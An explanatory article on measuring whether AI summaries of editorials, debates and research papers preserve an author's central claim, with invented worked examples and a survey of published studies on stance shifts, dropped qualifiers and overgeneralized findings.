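# Measuring whether machine summaries preserve an argument's central claim

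## What a summary of an argument has to keep

Automatic summarization uses software to shorten a text while keeping its most important content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarize news, meetings, research papers and public debates, and people often read the summary instead of the original. Researchers have developed many ways to check such summaries for accuracy. Syed, El Baff and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *News Editorials* that most of the collections used to build and test news summarizers consist of news reports. News reports inform readers about events, while an editorial, a speech or a research paper usually has a point to establish. A summary can mislead readers about that point even if every statement in it is accurate. To measure this failure, an evaluator first needs to know what an argument contains.

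### The parts of an argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* describes an argument as a collection of propositions in which a reasoner offers some as reasons for another. On this account, the structure comes from the reasoner's intentions and can't be determined from the sentences alone. For example, "Buses run every 25 minutes" just states a fact in a timetable, but it may be a reason to keep a law in a newspaper column about parking. Words such as "because" and "therefore" often signal reasons and conclusions, though writers also use them for other purposes.

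The central claim, or thesis, is the proposition a text argues for, together with the conditions the author attaches to it. It may concern what is true or what someone should do; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls arguments of the first kind theoretical and the second practical. A topic alone is not a central claim, because it takes no stance. In *Generating Informative Conclusions for Argumentative Texts*, Syed, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2021) require a conclusion to take a stance toward a specific target, and they add that some conclusions are much more informative than others. For a passage on how caffeine affects the body, "Caffeine improves physical performance" tells the reader more than "Caffeine is good," which gives little beyond the stance.

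Reasons are the statements an author offers to support the claim, and evidence is the facts, figures or testimony that back the reasons. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) represents these connections as a tree for each of 402 student essays, with the major claim at the root. The next level contains claims for or against the author's position, and the level below that contains premises, which include both reasons and evidence.

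Authors also limit what they assert. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave a well-known example in 1958, which Verheij (2009) explains in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. Harry was born in Bermuda, and people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, so Harry is presumably a British subject, unless his parents were aliens or he has become an American. Toulmin called "presumably" the "qualifier" and the exceptions the "rebuttal". Here "qualifier" has a wider meaning and covers any condition, limit of scope or degree of certainty that an author attaches to a claim. Qualifiers on the central claim are part of it, so "not until the buses improve" is a different claim from "never".

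A concession is a point the author grants to the other side while still arguing against that side. Linguists describe this move in Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), a method for mapping how the parts of a text relate. According to the RST site's *Relation Definitions*, the writer does not deny the conceded point, acknowledges that it seems to conflict with the favored statement, and expects readers to think better of the favored statement once they see that both can hold. In a sample essay by Stab and Gurevych, the writer admits that armies could misuse cloning and then concludes that cloning benefits humanity. Concessions are easy to mishandle, and the three people who marked up essays for that study often failed to mark a concession as a separate point against the claim when the two shared a sentence.

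These roles separate an argument from a list of facts. The items in a list have equal status, and a reader who misses one still understands the others. In an argument, the links between statements carry part of the meaning. The RST site's *Intro to RST* illustrates this with a short text about Charles Darwin. The text presents his significant contribution to geology as evidence that he worked as a geologist, without using the word "evidence" or anything like it. A summarizer can copy every fact from such a text and still lose the link between them.

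### Faithfulness, coverage and the central claim

The two main kinds of summarization system are extractive systems, which copy sentences or parts of sentences from the source, and abstractive systems, which write new ones, as a person usually would. An extractive summary can leave out the central claim even though every word comes from the source. Syed and colleagues had five readers identify the thesis of each of 266 editorials, then ran four extractive systems on the same texts. The best system captured the thesis chosen by at least three readers in little more than a third of the editorials.

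Evaluators usually check summaries using entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Buses run every 25 minutes" entails "buses run less often than every ten minutes", but not the reverse, because buses that run every 40 minutes also fit the second sentence. In practice, a human or machine judge checks each sentence of the summary separately to see whether the source supports it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prompts a language model to do this and to reject any sentence that contains an unsupported factual claim. Specialized entailment models can express the same judgment as a score.

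Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports what is in the summary. Coverage, which many researchers call completeness, is the degree to which what matters in the source appears in the summary. *DUALVIEW* (2026) gives typical definitions of both, which amount to two fractions:

- faithfulness = summary sentences without factual errors ÷ all summary sentences
- coverage = key facts of the source that appear in the summary ÷ all key facts of the source

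Some evaluators count smaller units, such as single facts. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) splits each summary into single facts and counts how many the source conversation supports. Whatever the unit, faithfulness and coverage are fractions with different denominators, and one can change without the other. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as a separate dimension that coverage scores do not assess.

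A summary preserves an argument's central claim if a person who reads only the summary can tell what the author argued for, and under what conditions. Neither fraction measures this third property. To test it, the evaluator needs a reference claim, which is a written statement of the central claim that the evaluator fixes before scoring. Who should write that statement is a separate question, but the source's author is an obvious candidate.

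### An invented example

The essay below, its figures and its three summaries are all inventions. Parking minimums themselves are real, and many cities have them.

> The city council wants to abolish parking minimums, which require developers to build a set number of parking spaces with every new home. The minimums do raise rents, and they add about $30,000 to the cost of building each apartment. Even so, the city should not abolish them until buses run every ten minutes. People give up their cars only when they have another dependable way to get to work. Buses here run every 25 minutes, and 70 percent of residents drive to work. If developers build homes without parking now, the new residents will fill the side streets with cars.

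The third sentence is the central claim, and "until buses run every ten minutes" is its qualifier. The second sentence contains two concessions. The author then gives two reasons, one about why people give up cars and one about the side streets, with two figures as evidence.

Summary A:

> The city council wants to abolish parking minimums, which require developers to build a set number of parking spaces with every new home. The minimums raise rents because they add about $30,000 to the cost of building each apartment. In this city, 70 percent of residents drive to work.

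Summary B:

> The city should not abolish parking minimums until buses run every ten minutes. The minimums raise rents. They add about $30,000 to the cost of building each apartment. Buses now run every 25 minutes. In this city, 80 percent of residents drive to work.

Summary C:

> The city should not abolish parking minimums. The minimums raise rents. They add about $30,000 to the cost of building each apartment. Buses now run every 25 minutes. In this city, 70 percent of residents drive to work.

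Every sentence in Summary A is accurate, but a reader who has only that summary will conclude that the author favors abolition, because it gives two costs of the minimums and no objection to scrapping them. Summary B has a wrong figure, 80 percent instead of the essay's 70, but its readers still learn exactly what the author wants. Readers of Summary C learn which side the author is on, but not the terms on which the author would accept a change. If a councilor proposed improving the buses first and then abolishing the minimums, these readers would wrongly think the author disagreed.

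The essay makes nine points, counting the council's plan and the definition of parking minimums as one each. The scores are as follows.

| Summary | Sentences the essay supports | Points covered | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Missing |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 | Complete |
| C | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 | Present without its condition |

Summary C loses a point because its first sentence omits the condition, which makes the claim stronger than the author's, so the essay does not entail it. A lenient judge might accept the sentence anyway because the author does oppose abolition today. Summary C would then also score 5 of 5, and Summary B, the only one that includes the whole central claim, would come last.

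Coverage gives no better guidance here. Summary A leads because the count gives the definition of parking minimums the same weight as the thesis. If an evaluator excluded the definition and the council's plan as background, Summary A would have 3 of 7 points and the other two would have 4 of 7. Summary A would then correctly rank last, but Summaries B and C would still tie, even though only one of them keeps the author's condition.

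Other combinations are just as easy to construct. A summary consisting only of the essay's third sentence, the thesis, is fully faithful and preserves the central claim, but it covers one of the nine points. One that copies the other eight points and omits the thesis is fully faithful and has almost full coverage, but it loses the central claim. One that reproduces the whole essay and adds six false sentences has full coverage and keeps the central claim, but it is unfaithful.

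The writer of Summary A, whether a person or a model, chose the wrong sentences. Ranking it above Summary B is a measurement fault, which better writing would not fix. If someone corrected the percentage in Summary B, it would score 5 of 5 and only tie with Summary A, because the misleading summary already has the highest possible score. A company that used sentence support to choose among three systems would pick the one that wrote Summary A, and a developer who trained a model to raise that score would have no reason to steer it away from similar misleading summaries.

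The score's denominator is the number of sentences in the summary, so omitting the thesis does not lower the score, and an error in a minor figure lowers it as much as a lost condition. Judging the summary as a whole does not help, because if the essay entails each of Summary A's five sentences, it also entails all five together. The false impression comes from which of the essay's claims the summary includes and which it leaves out.

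Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, made the same point about news summaries. They observed that most researchers had counted a summary as unfaithful only when the source did not entail it. They asked people to look for misleading summaries as well, and found that 4.9 percent of 1,600 extractive summaries misled readers even though no pronoun or connecting word had been separated from the context it depended on. This shows that real systems produce the problem, but the figure comes from news articles and from systems older than today's language models, so it does not estimate how often current models lose an author's thesis. Zhang and colleagues widened the meaning of "unfaithful" to include such cases. Keeping faithfulness narrow and scoring the central claim separately would let an evaluator see which of the two went wrong.

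### Texts with several claims, or none

The parking essay is an easy case because its author states one claim in one sentence, and student essays are often similar. The three annotators who worked with Stab and Gurevych agreed 97.9 percent of the time on whether a sentence contained the major claim, with a kappa of 0.877 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Editorials are harder. At least three of five readers chose a common thesis passage in 61 percent of the editorials that Syed and colleagues studied, and at least four did so in only 25 percent. The two studies measured agreement differently, so their results are only roughly comparable, but editorial writers do often imply a thesis without stating it.

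Forum posts often leave their central claim implicit in the body. Syed and colleagues examined 200 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people present an opinion for others to challenge and must sum it up in the title. The body of the post contained the title's claim word for word in 12.8 percent of cases and in paraphrase in another 24.1 percent. In 57.8 percent, a reader had to infer it. An evaluator who wants to check whether a summary kept the thesis sentence will often find no such sentence in the post, so the reference claim has to be a new statement of what the author meant.

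A debate has many speakers and often several proposals, so it needs a reference claim for each position that matters. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, treat every contested provision separately and check whether a summary keeps the balance of support and opposition to it. In their worked example, one of two proposals has the support of only a quarter of the relevant arguments. A summary that leaves out the arguments against it makes the support look unanimous, much as Summary A does for abolition. The same summary represents the other proposal correctly, so its average score for keeping the balance is 0.5. There is good reason to report the result for each proposal, because the average hides that readers would be wrong about one and right about the other.

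Some texts have no central claim. A news report may only inform, and some argumentative texts survey the positions on a question without taking one. Even on ChangeMyView, where the rules require a stance, Syed and colleagues could not derive the stated conclusion from 5.3 percent of the posts. For a text without a thesis, the evaluator should record that there is no reference claim, score only faithfulness and coverage, and check that the summary does not attribute to the author an opinion they never expressed.

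## Errors to look for in summaries of opinion and debate

A reference claim is what a summary should have kept, but evaluators also need to know how summaries usually lose it. A short invented newspaper column can illustrate five errors to look for in summaries of opinion and debate.

> Free entry has doubled attendance at the city museum. Even so, the museum should charge adults $10 until it has paid for its new roof. The old one leaks onto the paintings, and the city will not pay for the repair. The director opposes a charge because she fears it would keep poorer families away, but those families could apply for free passes. The museum café, which loses money, should also raise its prices.

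| Error | Faulty summary | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Concession reported as the author's view | According to the author, free entry has doubled attendance at the museum. | The author wants entry to stay free. |
| Changed stance | The author discusses whether the museum should charge for entry. | The author has not taken a side. |
| Dropped qualifier | The museum should charge adults $10. | The author wants a permanent charge. |
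| Lost opposition | The museum should charge adults $10 until it has paid for its new roof, because the old one leaks. | Nobody at the museum objects. |
| Side point promoted to the main one | The museum café loses money and should raise its prices. | The column is about the café. |

Only the summary without the time limit fails a strict entailment check, because the column supports the other four.

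An evaluator can catch misreported concessions by first marking the source passages that deal with the other side's case. Similarly, in the annotation guide for opinion essays in *Argument Collapse* (2026), the label "support" applies only to paragraphs that develop the writer's own reasoning, not to those that engage with an opposing position. A summary that repeats a point from an opposing-view paragraph needs a word like "although" or "admits" to show where the author stands.

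When a text has several speakers, the same confusion can lead a summary to credit views to the wrong person. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, checked by hand 880 sentences from three web browsers' summaries of US political news. Of these, 163 were inaccurate, and 51 of the inaccurate sentences had attribution errors, the most common kind. Typically, one person had said X and another had said Y, and the summary attributed both statements to both people.

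A summary can change a source's stance by reversing or softening it. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, constructed a reversal to test evaluation metrics. The source condemned Florida governor Ron DeSantis's proposal for an election police force as a threat to democracy, but the faulty summary had it praising the proposal. Softening is harder to spot because the summary doesn't contradict the source. Xia and colleagues give a real case in which an article "argues" that blaming Donald Trump for something is misleading in one browser's summary, but "discusses whether" Trump is responsible in another's.

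A summary can drop a qualifier by changing only a few words. One browser summary stated that Trump "has not attempted" to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley or her supporters, but the article's wording was "has made few attempts". To catch such errors, the checklist for machine judges in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a question about whether the summary presents a speculative or conditional statement as a definite fact. Summaries of research papers can make a similar error by overgeneralizing the findings.

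Omitting the opposing view does the least harm in a column with one author, since the thesis survives. It matters more in a debate, where the disagreement is much of what a reader needs to know. A summary can also omit a position between the two main sides. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave language models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles to summarize together. Centrist content made up between 4 and 22 percent of the output, compared with a third in an even split. Most of the models overrepresented the right, though some smaller ones leaned left. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) found a pro-Democratic tilt in several models' summaries of US news. The direction of the tilt seems to depend on the model, so no fixed correction would suit them all.

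### An early count of misleading summaries

Zhang, Wan and Bansal made the first systematic count of errors that occur even when a system copies every word from the source. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which gave 1,600 summaries. Four annotators with training in computer science spent about three months checking the summaries for five problems. At least one of the five appeared in 30.3 percent of the summaries.

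| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries | Entailed by the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | No |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 15.4% | Usually |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment attaches to the wrong neighbor | 1.1% | No |
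| Incomplete discourse | A linking word such as "but" has lost the statement it answers | 10.7% | Usually |
| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% | Yes |

Several of their examples come from summaries of an article about trash on Mount Everest. One system placed the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", as if the climbers had died while cleaning rather than while trying to reach the top. Another system copied a sentence beginning "That's why", about an Indian army team that planned to collect the trash, and put it after a sentence about how few climbers reach the summit. "That" referred to the trash in the article, but in the summary the clean-up seems to follow from the failed climbs. Both summaries assert a connection that the journalist never made, so the article entails neither of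 them.

The incomplete types are different because the summary can still be true. Suppose a source reads "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple," and the summary reads "He eats an apple." If "he" is John, the summary is true, so Zhang and colleagues count it as entailed, but a reader who takes "he" to be Jack will believe something false. A summary that opens with "But they do leave their trash" is also true, though the reader never learns what the "but" contrasts with.

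Summaries in the misleading category are grammatically complete. The annotators put a summary of an article about a steak-eating contest in this category because it could make readers think that football players and professional wrestlers had won and had eaten 13 pounds of steak. This category is the closest to the errors in the museum column, and it was the hardest to agree on. Two annotators judged each of the 1,600 summaries. Of these, 149 were called misleading by at least one annotator, but only 79 by both, even after each had seen the other's reasons. The published rate of 4.9 percent counts only those 79. Counting all 149 would raise it to 9.3 percent.

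A current language model usually writes its own sentences, so it should rarely leave a pronoun without a clear referent, although Zhang and colleagues note that all five problems can also occur in newly written summaries. The ranking of systems may not carry over to opinion writing, because the method with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article. That suits news reports, which put the main facts first, but a columnist may open with an anecdote or with the view they are about to attack.

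### Measuring shifts in stance and tone

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P3SUM*, tested directly whether summaries change an article's political stance. They had six systems, including two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, summarize 500 news articles, and a classifier labeled each article and summary as left, center or right. Depending on the system, 55 to 62 percent of the summaries received a different label from the original article. Three of the systems also scored between 0.84 and 0.94 out of 1 on an automatic test of factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues concluded that the summaries were mostly accurate but picked out certain sides of the argument.

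Classifier error is a simpler and often overlooked possible explanation for the finding that systems change the stance of more than half of articles. If a classifier labeled summaries at random, its label would differ from the article's two thirds of the time, and the reported rates are not far below that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier makes mistakes, recognizes only three positions and reflects US politics. When they applied it to reference summaries written by people, it also registered a change in 57 percent of those from CNN and the Daily Mail and 61 percent of those from the BBC. In 38 percent of the BBC cases, the label moved from left to right. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that human summaries also distort the author's view. It seems at least as likely that the classifier treats a single sentence differently from a full article.

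People checked 150 summaries, all from the paper's own new model, which was built to preserve stance. They judged that 59 percent kept the article's stance, and the classifier's figure for the model was 54 percent. These similar averages don't show that the people and the classifier agreed on individual summaries, and the check did not cover the six systems behind the main finding.

A summary can also lose an article's thesis while keeping its political label. In one of the paper's examples, a centrist article describes how Joe Biden will confront a divided country and a complex set of difficulties, and uses exit polls as part of the evidence. The new model's summary reports only that the polls revealed sharp differences between groups of voters. The classifier labeled the summary "center", so it counted as a success even though it presents a side point as the main one. P3SUM gives good reason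 to test for changed stances, but "more than half" is not a reliable estimate of how often they happen.

Tone is easier to label than political stance. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label texts and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The summaries came from four models, all of them small or now old. Depending on the model, the label changed between text and summary for 14.5 to 34.5 percent of 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 21.9 to 26.2 percent of 1,000 news interviews.

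Most of these changes were to or from neutral. Flips between positive and negative occurred in at most 4 percent of the review summaries and under 1 percent of the interview summaries. Tone is a poor guide to whether a summary has kept an argument, although a softened review can still matter to a shopper. For example, "The museum should charge adults" and "the museum should not charge adults" have similar tones but opposite meanings. Zhang and colleagues had tested this kind of measure against human judgment and found that the gap in sentiment between article and summary correlated at only 0.14 with the annotators' "misleading" labels, where 1 would be a perfect match.

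Alessa and colleagues also measured which part of the source each summary most resembled. In 4 to 8 percent of cases, the summary resembled the opening third more than the middle by more than a set margin. They did not test opinion columns, where the same bias toward the opening could lead a summary to present an opening concession as the thesis.

### What is known about current models

The browser audit comes closest to a large test of recent products. In February and March 2026, Xia and colleagues opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, and saved each browser's default summary. A language model rated every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. About 31 percent of the slanted articles received a less slanted summary, and about 95 percent of the neutral articles received a neutral one. Edge's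 summaries reduced the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones.

These ratings look steadier than the labels in P3SUM, since neutral articles rarely changed category. In a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, the ratings matched a human annotator's 80 percent of the time. So the softening is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

Whether reduced slant counts as an error depends on the text. Xia and colleagues treat it as mostly an improvement, but note that the reader's version is further from what the journalist intended. That may be worthwhile for a news report, but the slant of an opinion column may be its thesis, and removing it changes the stance. The audit reports results by browser, outlet and topic, but not separately for opinion pieces. A classifier rated only about 7 percent of the articles as mainly opinion or personal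 anecdote, so little can be learned about them from the overall averages.

The same browsers' summaries sometimes made a claim stronger. Xia and colleagues read articles whose summaries were more negative or fearful than the originals in all three browsers. They found that the summaries had weakened the hedging and dropped context that softened the criticism. One article spent 20 paragraphs on whether the government would send the promised "DOGE dividend" checks, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. Its summaries opened with short, explicit claims, for example that the checks would almost certainly not be sent.

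*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three language models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning it steered the reader toward one interpretation. In one example, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A system wrote instead that a "growing scandal" had hit the country. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often had a higher share of framed summaries than the human writers did. On political news, nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate of about 53 percent.

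To calibrate the votes, an expert labeled 320 of the summaries. The expert agreed with 78 percent of the "framed" votes and found framing in 16 percent of the summaries that the models had labeled unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted their rates accordingly. But the label records whether a summary has a slant, and a summary of an editorial should have the editorial's slant. This measure would therefore penalize a summary of an opinion piece for keeping the thesis.

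Researchers have rarely tested current models on editorials, essays, and historical or philosophical texts. Cunningham and colleagues' work on parliamentary debates is a partial exception. *AutoJourn* (2026), which presents a system for summarizing the "agree" and "disagree" sides of a topic, states that there is no established benchmark for summarizing several perspectives while preserving their stances. Almost all the rates above come from news, interviews or product reviews, so an organization that needs to know how often its summarizer loses an author's thesis will have to count the errors in a sample of its own texts.

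### When selection becomes misrepresentation

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission isn't an error in itself. The museum summary that keeps the thesis is better without the café. Whether an omission is an error depends on what readers conclude from what remains.

*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for news previews, the headline and image that people see on social media before they click. A language model describes what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then what a reader would understand from the full article. If the two accounts differ substantially on what happened or what it implies, the preview counts as misleading, even if it is accurate. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people who have broken the law, while the article reports public concern about aggressive operations that affect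 ordinary immigrants.

A summary's choice of what to include misrepresents an argument when someone who has read only the summary would draw a conclusion about the author's position that a reader of the full text would reject. To check for this, an evaluator can ask both readers what the author argues for and under what conditions, then compare their answers. For a debate, the evaluator can ask them where each side stands.

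This test separates summaries that give readers a false belief from those that only leave a gap in their knowledge. "This column is about museum entry fees" is a poor summary because it omits the author's view, but readers can tell that the view is missing, so it doesn't misrepresent anyone. "According to the author, free entry has doubled attendance" misrepresents the author if this is only a supporting point, because readers expect a summary to give the main point and will assume this is it. The same sentence wouldn't mislead them under the heading "Attendance figures mentioned in the column".

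Lack of space is often a weak excuse for these errors. Stating the time limit in the museum column takes eight words. Li and colleagues added at most three words when they rewrote misleading headlines. They kept only the headlines they could fix this way, so their collection shows that short rewrites can work, but not how often they do.

Their work also doesn't show how common misleading previews are, because they built the collection of 6,000 to be half misleading and half not. The collection contains only clear cases, on which two language models gave the same verdict. Human annotators agreed with more than 94 percent of those verdicts. Some models still did badly on these cases. One with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) caught 42 percent of the misleading previews, and a version with 235 billion caught 76 percent. Both passed at least 95 percent of the harmless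 ones.

Real samples also contain unclear cases, such as the 70 summaries that only one of Zhang and colleagues' two annotators considered misleading. An evaluator should have at least two people read each summary, and report how many summaries misled at least one reader and how many misled all of them.

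## Errors to look for in summaries of research papers

The central claim of a research paper is usually a finding, qualified by who took part in the study, what the researchers compared, at what dose and for how long. Columnists tend to state qualifiers openly, with words such as "until", but researchers often express them in the phrase that names the participants or in the tense of a verb. A summarizer can therefore drop a qualifier while seeming only to tidy the prose.

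Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, look for three changes that widen a finding. A result about particular people can become a generic statement, a present-tense sentence about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no "some", "many" or "75 percent" to limit it. A past-tense report of what happened in one study can move into the present tense and seem to hold everywhere. A description can also become a recommendation. The examples below come from summaries they collected, with the medical terms simplified.

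| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Particular group to generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. |
| Past to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats per day than avoiding caffeine. | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats. |
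| Description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease. | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for patients with heart disease. |

Some of these changes are more serious than others. The coffee summary alters little except the tense, and the abstract on the Mediterranean diet already comes close to a recommendation. Much more was lost when LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, summarized a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. In the trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In the summary, the drug was simply "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor who read only that sentence would not know the dose, the comparison or how long the researchers followed the patients.

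One of the examples also turns an association into a cause. In a study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Women with healthier habits may differ in other ways that explain some of the lower risk. Peters and Chin-Yee list this example as a change of tense. An evaluator should record the causal claim separately, because correcting the tense would not fix it.

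### How often models widen findings

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the other six were newer ones that they tested in March 2025. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 covered 100 full-length medical articles.

Two coders labeled each text "generalized" if its results included at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding claim, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The coders counted an overgeneralization whenever a summary had a generalized conclusion and its source did not. They did not judge whether the broad claim was justified.

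The next table gives those counts for the newer models, which summarized 100 medical abstracts. In the simple condition, the prompt only asked for a summary. In the accuracy condition, it also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Overgeneralized, simple prompt | Overgeneralized, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
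| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Peters and Chin-Yee's best-known figure is that the three worst models overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. They calculated each percentage by subtracting the number of abstracts with generalized conclusions, 20, from the number of summaries with them. For DeepSeek with the simple prompt, 46 minus 20 gives 26, which is below the 29 in the table because three of its summaries were narrower than their sources. The upper figure understates the problem in one respect, because 20 abstracts were already broad and LLaMA 3.3 widened 73 of the remaining 80.

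Changes in the opposite direction were rare among the newer models, at most seven in 100 under any prompt, so careless paraphrasing in both directions can't explain the pattern. The models varied widely, and summaries from GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but that trend comes mainly from ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek.

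To compare models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new studies for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries were broad, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 percent of the models' were, a little more than twice as many. That is still a large difference, but it comes from three models and unusually careful human writers. The difference might have been smaller if the models had been compared with press officers, who have more reason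 to exaggerate.

Asking for accuracy made summaries more likely to be labeled "generalized" overall, with an odds ratio of 1.90 relative to the simple prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that a warning against inaccuracy might work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, though they did not test this. Another possible explanation is length. A model may write a longer summary when the prompt stresses accuracy, which gives it more chances to include a broad claim, and one such claim is enough to earn the label. The analysis adjusted for the prompt, repeated testing and temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies, but not for length.

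A prompt telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent, but most chatbot users can't change this setting.

### Whether broader wording misleads readers

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that this coding detects changes in wording but doesn't show that they would mislead anyone. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and researchers routinely go further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a study means, which requires some generalizing. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this, writing that generic statements can make science more accessible and that evidence sometimes justifies them.

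An experiment on health headlines supports the objection, but only for tense. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) found no difference in how widely readers thought generic and past-tense headlines applied. Readers did rate generic headlines as slightly more generalizable than headlines with "some".

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how different groups read such sentences. The human participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each took the same survey 50 times. The survey used 18 research conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", each written as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Respondents rated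 how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales.

Participants overall judged past-tense conclusions to be 0.36 points less broad than generics, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points less broad. The groups also disagreed about the generics.

| Group | Breadth of generics, compared with laypeople's ratings | Credibility of generics, compared with laypeople's ratings |
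|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may mean something narrower than a lay reader will understand. The differences in breadth are modest, at about half a point or less. The models' ratings don't show how the models write summaries, but they are a reason for caution about LLM judges, because a judge that rates generic claims as highly credible may not flag one that a summarizer introduces.

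Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant result of medium size. Among the human participants, 64 percent chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6 percent chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording 52 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's choices usually matched those of the human participants.

This result helps the objection more than it might seem to, because some of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as errors use the wording that most people in the later study preferred. The 2025 coding counts a generic as an overgeneralization even after "the study suggests that", and the full sentence about enoxaparin began with those words.

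This objection doesn't refute the main finding, however. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full articles with the articles themselves, and the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the summaries, which the caution of abstracts can't explain. Clelland and Haigh note that people accept generics on little evidence and that generics can remain true despite exceptions, so a reader can't tell from "dulaglutide is effective" how many patients benefited. When someone asks only for a summary, any inference the model adds will look like the researchers' own.

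As with opinion pieces, evaluators can identify harmless changes by comparing what readers would conclude from the summary and from the full text. A change of tense alone is a reason to look more closely. It is an error if the summary also omits a population, dose, comparison or time limit that the finding depends on. Summaries that present an association as a cause, or add advice the researchers did not give, nearly always mislead readers.

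### A year-long test by science writers

The press team at the journal *Science* sends reporters short summaries of new papers. For about a year from the end of 2023, it had ChatGPT Plus summarize roughly 64 papers that the team's writers had already covered. Abigail Eisenstadt, the staff writer who led the test, described it in two interviews: The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025) and Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*.

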